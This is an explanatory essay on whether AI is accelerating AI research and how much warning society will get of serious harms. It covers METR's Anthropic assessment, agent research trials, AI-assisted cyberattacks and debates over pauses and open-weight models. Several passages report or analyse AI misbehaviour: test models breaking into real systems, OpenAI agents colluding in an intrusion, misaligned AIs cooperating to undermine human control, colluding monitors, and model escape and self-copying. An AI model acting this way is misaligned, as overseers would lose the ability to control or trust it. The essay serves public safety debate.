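A small team from METR, where Cotra now works, has since spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

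The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the case on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released.

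Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

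These findings don't address Narayanan's condition, which was about authority rather than speed. In September, before METR published its assessment, he commented on an Anthropic chart of how much of its work the company had automated. The highest level, which he took to mean full autonomy on individual tasks, was still at 0%. He warned against treating the automation of tasks as proof of faster progress, or faster progress as proof that AI could improve itself without people. METR has since provided evidence of faster progress, but not of AI running the research.

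Narayanan expects people to keep the work that connects one task to the next, because it is hard to specify and so hard to hand over. Cotra agrees that this would hold AI back. She told 80,000 Hours that progress could become extremely fast only if AI also did most of the management, approval and review. She would like companies to publish the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. That would come much closer to measuring AI's authority than the amount of code it writes.

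### From faster researchers to faster progress

A doubling of overall progress implies that AI is making Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated the size of that speedup.

Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If better methods used to supply half of it, and growth in computing power has not changed, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra used a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, doubling that rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

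New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Allowing for this, Cotra put the current gain at very roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report informally. She compared it to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside.

As in the drug example, a tenfold gain in one input has produced a much smaller gain overall. But the seven years of drug trials set a minimum time, whereas Cotra's model has no minimum, so more labour always helps. If AI experiments work more like drug trials, progress will stop accelerating once researchers are mainly waiting for computers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress already rules out the strictest versions of this limit. The doubling does not rule out a limit that takes effect later, which he had always found more plausible.

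Computing power may also explain part of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computing power for experiments probably was. He also argues that METR's findings are relevant only to how far AI can automate AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields, which is Narayanan's original objection. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, gives a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or exceed top experts at nearly all mental work.

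### Can AI do the research itself?

Narayanan and others have tested whether agents can carry out a research project without human direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble a model's training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's work. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

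Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to broken computing environments and hundreds of experiments. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to run into errors they could not resolve. The authors also found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own.

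The agents failed in what they did next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no solution of this kind existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

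Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that core members of the team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although it found better data. Stronger models have since replaced both of the models tested. In November, Kapoor and colleagues still described these as their first results and planned to repeat the evaluations regularly with improved models.

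The rejections are compatible with METR's estimate, because researchers can work much faster if they choose the direction and AI does the engineering, even if AI would choose badly by itself. The agents also lacked the same skills that Cotra had identified. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year a leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. When she revisited the forecast on Planned Obsolescence early that year, she kept it at about 10% because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years.

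AI's results in mathematics and theoretical computer science make it hard to believe that it simply lacks creativity. Cotra reported in another post on Planned Obsolescence that by August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that proof-checking software had verified. AI has since settled more famous problems. Cotra judged that AI's progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, though several people told her that agents still could not explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves.

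In mathematics, an agent can try thousands of ideas and use software to reject every faulty proof. AI research has no equivalent software for judging whether an experiment was worth running or whether its result matters. AI reviewers might eventually make these judgments, and developers could then train agents to satisfy them. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers rejected nearly every draft, as the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected good research too.

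## Harms that need no wide adoption, and how much warning to expect

AI could cause a disaster as soon as one person with a capable enough system wants to do harm, whereas it can't replace every lawyer until even the most cautious court and law firm accept it. Cotra told Narayanan that they seemed to be "almost flipping between existential and universal quantifiers", a logician's terms for "some" and "every". Narayanan was forecasting when AI would change every part of society, while Cotra was asking when some use of it would first go badly wrong. She was especially worried about illegitimate uses, because regulation and people's preferences don't restrain them the way they restrain helpful ones. She thought that if society got past those early dangers, it might still end up in the gradual world that Narayanan described.

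Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that slow diffusion supports their forecast for jobs but not their view of misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They base their view of misuse on the offence-defence balance (whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on resilience (society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm).

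Misuse doesn't depend on wide adoption, so much less of the speed limit applies to it. Reliability also matters less to attackers. Nobody would use a shopping agent that failed 99 times out of 100. But suppose a hacking agent breaks into 1% of the networks it tries, its attempts are independent, and its owner loses almost nothing when it fails. After 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of having broken into at least one. Slow adoption can even add to the danger, because a hospital has to test, approve and install the tools that would protect it, while attackers can skip those steps.

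Narayanan and Kapoor see many chances for society to intervene because they think harms come mostly from deployment. Events in the summer of 2026 made the line between development and deployment less clear. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems while their developers were still testing them for security, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

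### Three reasons to expect warning

Cotra thought she and Narayanan differed most on how quickly serious risks would emerge, and with how little warning. When she asked why he expected plenty of warning, he gave three reasons. He expected progress to be continuous by default. He thought researchers could help make it continuous by how they organised their work. And he thought policy would be in a very bad position otherwise, because the case for costly precautions would have the same structure as one for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow.

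Narayanan values continuity because it lets society build what he called an "immune system". He would assume that every model can escape its developer's control and copy itself, rather than rely on that being difficult. He thinks many safety proposals make the world more fragile because they keep a danger out completely until the barrier fails, and people then face it at full strength with no practice. If weak models spread first, defences can improve as the models do.

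Cotra wanted the world to work like this but was not confident that it would. She described a range of possibilities, from a single brilliant algorithm invented in a basement to a process that needs billions of data points for each job. The more data AI needs, the more likely harms are to appear in small forms first, giving people many chances to respond. She thought AI could plausibly end up close to the single-algorithm extreme. If most of its impact also comes late, progress could look smooth to an AI company's staff and abrupt to everyone else.

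Steady progress can also produce a sudden change in what AI can do. The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. An attack like this has many steps, so small gains on each step compound. If an attack has 50 steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing the whole attack rises from 8% to 61%.

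The same result tests Narayanan's second reason. He told Cotra that if no early warning came, the most likely explanation would be that people had not done enough of the right kinds of measurement. The institute was measuring the right thing, but *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the speed of progress still caught it off guard. It did have a clear warning of where AI was heading, though not of how soon it would get there. In April it had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, which simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company.

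Narayanan's third reason is about what governments can justify, not whether a warning will come. A danger could exist without warning signs, though it would be very hard to make policy for. His demand for evidence was still reasonable. He asked people who want intervention to propose something continuous and observable in the real world, and Cotra suggested tracking how much authority AI companies give their own systems. Narayanan replied that this kind of transparency was a way to achieve continuity.

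Cotra raised another objection that applies even if progress is gradual. Narayanan's approach relies on people using AI to defend against AI. If AI systems are collectively very powerful and systematically misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, they might cooperate to undermine human control. People could not then trust some of them to keep the others in check.

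Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. All three would miss only one such action in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but they could miss one in ten, no better than a single monitor, if they shared a flaw or colluded. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents worked together to break into another company's systems, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". The incident showed that agents can cooperate in ways their developers do not want, but it was also the kind of limited early failure that Narayanan expected to see first.

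### Cybersecurity as a test case

Cotra believed there was a level of AI capability that humanity should not reach without protective measures, which might take years to put in place. Narayanan said this depended on information that nobody had yet. He would be convinced if the balance in cybersecurity shifted towards attackers as AI became more capable, but in April 2025 he saw no evidence of such a shift in any field.

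Narayanan disputed the common argument that attackers have the advantage because a large system may have a million points to probe and they need only one that is weak. He answered that defenders can automate the search too, and that good systems have several layers of protection. He wanted to measure the balance between attackers and defenders by having automated versions of each compete regularly, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016. Its defensive systems had to respond within seconds and handle the whole job of securing a complex system.

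Narayanan said that, as far as he knew, nobody had repeated the contest. DARPA was running a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, but the task was different. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems in the original contest attacked their opponents' software and defended their own, while those in the new one looked for flaws in real open-source software and repaired them. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. A repair earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, with less for late submissions.

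The systems found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year earlier, in the semifinal, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. Repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. With extra prize money from DARPA, the finalists went on to find 83 flaws in widely used software by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

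These are good results for defenders, but they do not show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because nobody was trying to exploit the flaws before the systems could repair them. The contest also left out the slowest part of defence, getting thousands of organisations to install a repair. British plans come closer to what Narayanan wanted. In July 2026 Computer Weekly described a national system in which "red" and "blue" agents would work together to find weaknesses and defend against them.

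In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. This gave defenders a head start, which helps only those who can act before attackers have something similar.

By September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and Martin reported no comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Automated systems work well when success is easy to measure. An attacker's program either gets in or doesn't, but defence often has no clear measure of success. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

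Chismon was describing something very like the speed limit that Narayanan saw for shopping agents, but one that restrains only defenders.

The attacks came soon afterwards. On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models, or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy to detect, though future ones might not be.

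Defenders were warned about three months before the rise in attacks began. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months rather than years. Recognising the rise then took almost three months. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, officials were still saying that experts had not seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws coming to light. The two statements may be based on counts of different things, but they still suggest that even a specialist agency can take weeks to see a change that is already under way.

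A rise in attacks is not quite the evidence Narayanan asked for, because attacks could increase for a while and then fall as defenders catch up. The defence think tank RUSI published a commentary predicting something like this, since easy-to-use hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s and then became standard equipment for defenders too. But "preventable by good practice" is less reassuring than it sounds, because many organisations have neglected good practice for years and AI has made that neglect more dangerous.

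Narayanan has become more cautious about cybersecurity. In 2025 he told Cotra that it was in "a pretty good place". In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, he and Kapoor wrote that AI might upset the balance again, as computer worms once did, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They recalled that for a short time in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Society recovered through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers.

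### Pauses and open-weight models

Cotra and Narayanan both thought the world was badly prepared for pandemics even without AI, so Cotra used a pandemic threat as her example of a serious warning. She imagined a randomised trial showing that AI could guide ordinary high-school students through making smallpox and help them get past suppliers' checks. She asked whether Narayanan would then support pausing AI development until those checks were stronger and AI could no longer help students do this.

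He hoped that earlier tests would show the danger approaching, so that governments could respond gradually. He also thought, with low confidence, that controlling the materials would be better than controlling the AI, and he considered a pause one of the least effective ways to reduce the risk. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Suppliers could screen orders and verify their customers, and better screening would also help against attackers who did not use AI.

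Cotra pressed him on what to do in the meantime if the first trial gave this result. Narayanan said he could then see a case for "some version of a pause", provided the evidence was compelling and a pause would limit attackers' access. A pause would limit access only if open-weight models, which anyone can run and nobody can recall, were well behind the best closed ones.

This condition leaves little time. If open-weight models were six months behind and a company withdrew a dangerous closed model on the day of its release, attackers would have an equivalent model six months later, unless developers of open-weight models stopped as well. The pause would work only if governments could secure the supply of materials by then. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at no more than a few months. There was no gap left for the cyberattacks that the NCSC described, because attackers were already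 using open-weight models.

Cotra said that if a trial in 2027 revealed the danger, people might wish they had restricted open-weight models in 2025. She was confused about whether to restrict them, because they also let outsiders see what AI can do and carry out safety research without a company's permission. Narayanan agreed that the option to restrict them had some value but doubted that it outweighed the drawbacks. He first wanted to know whether a lack of the kind of advice AI gives is what holds attackers back, and how restrictions compare with other defences.

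He also thought that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed action against speculative risks. His example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Although the bill was fairly weak, powerful companies and scholars who objected on principle had united against it.

Narayanan's demand for evidence first is reasonable for most technologies but harder to defend for open-weight models. A government can later lift an unnecessary restriction, but nobody can take back a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions tend to grow, because once a government decides which models the public may have, each new technology gives it a reason to extend that power.

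### Transparency and resilience

Cotra and Narayanan agreed much more easily on transparency. Narayanan strongly supported letting outsiders see how AI companies use their own systems, which he thought would restrict freedom much less than banning open-weight models. He asked why anyone would campaign for a ban if they could not even achieve transparency. Cotra agreed that measurement and transparency could help show whether the world was heading where she feared.

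The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), called the "normal technology" essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI he had seen, and found that it fitted much of the economic evidence. He was far less convinced about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight Institute reply summarises his argument that AI has capabilities even its developers don't foresee, including dangerous ones, and that this could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

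They reply that extraordinary measures tend to address harms that have not happened, burden people who did not cause them, and bypass normal democratic procedures. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the methods for building it are widely known. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could suddenly make controls on AI ineffective, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

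They do not reject every restriction. They think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders useful time, and they call US export controls on chips a modest step. But they argue that if restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, the priority should be to prepare for its arrival.

But preparation is also slow. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for being good at this. Hospitals and schools would have to change how they work, which by Kapoor and Narayanan's own theory takes a long time. If attackers obtain a new capability within months and defenders need years, resilience will often arrive late. This is a reason to start early, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, but it also strengthens the case for measures that give defenders more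 time.

Kapoor and Narayanan had already agreed on some points about safety with people who expect much faster change. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground*, their joint statement with the *AI 2027* team. Both sides said that nobody had solved how to align AI with human intentions, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI independent control of critical systems. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and whistleblowers to have stronger protection.

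They also agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it led to superintelligence. Cotra had described a similar danger to Narayanan.

One of their shared forecasts already looks too cautious. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but in 2026 it settled open problems in mathematics. So even when the two sides agree on when a change will come, it may come sooner.

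Kapoor and Narayanan's main remaining disagreement with the *AI 2027* team about safety is close to the one between Cotra and Narayanan over whether people can rely on AI to check AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment helps but other ways of controlling AI can provide much of the protection. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems, but expects those other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.
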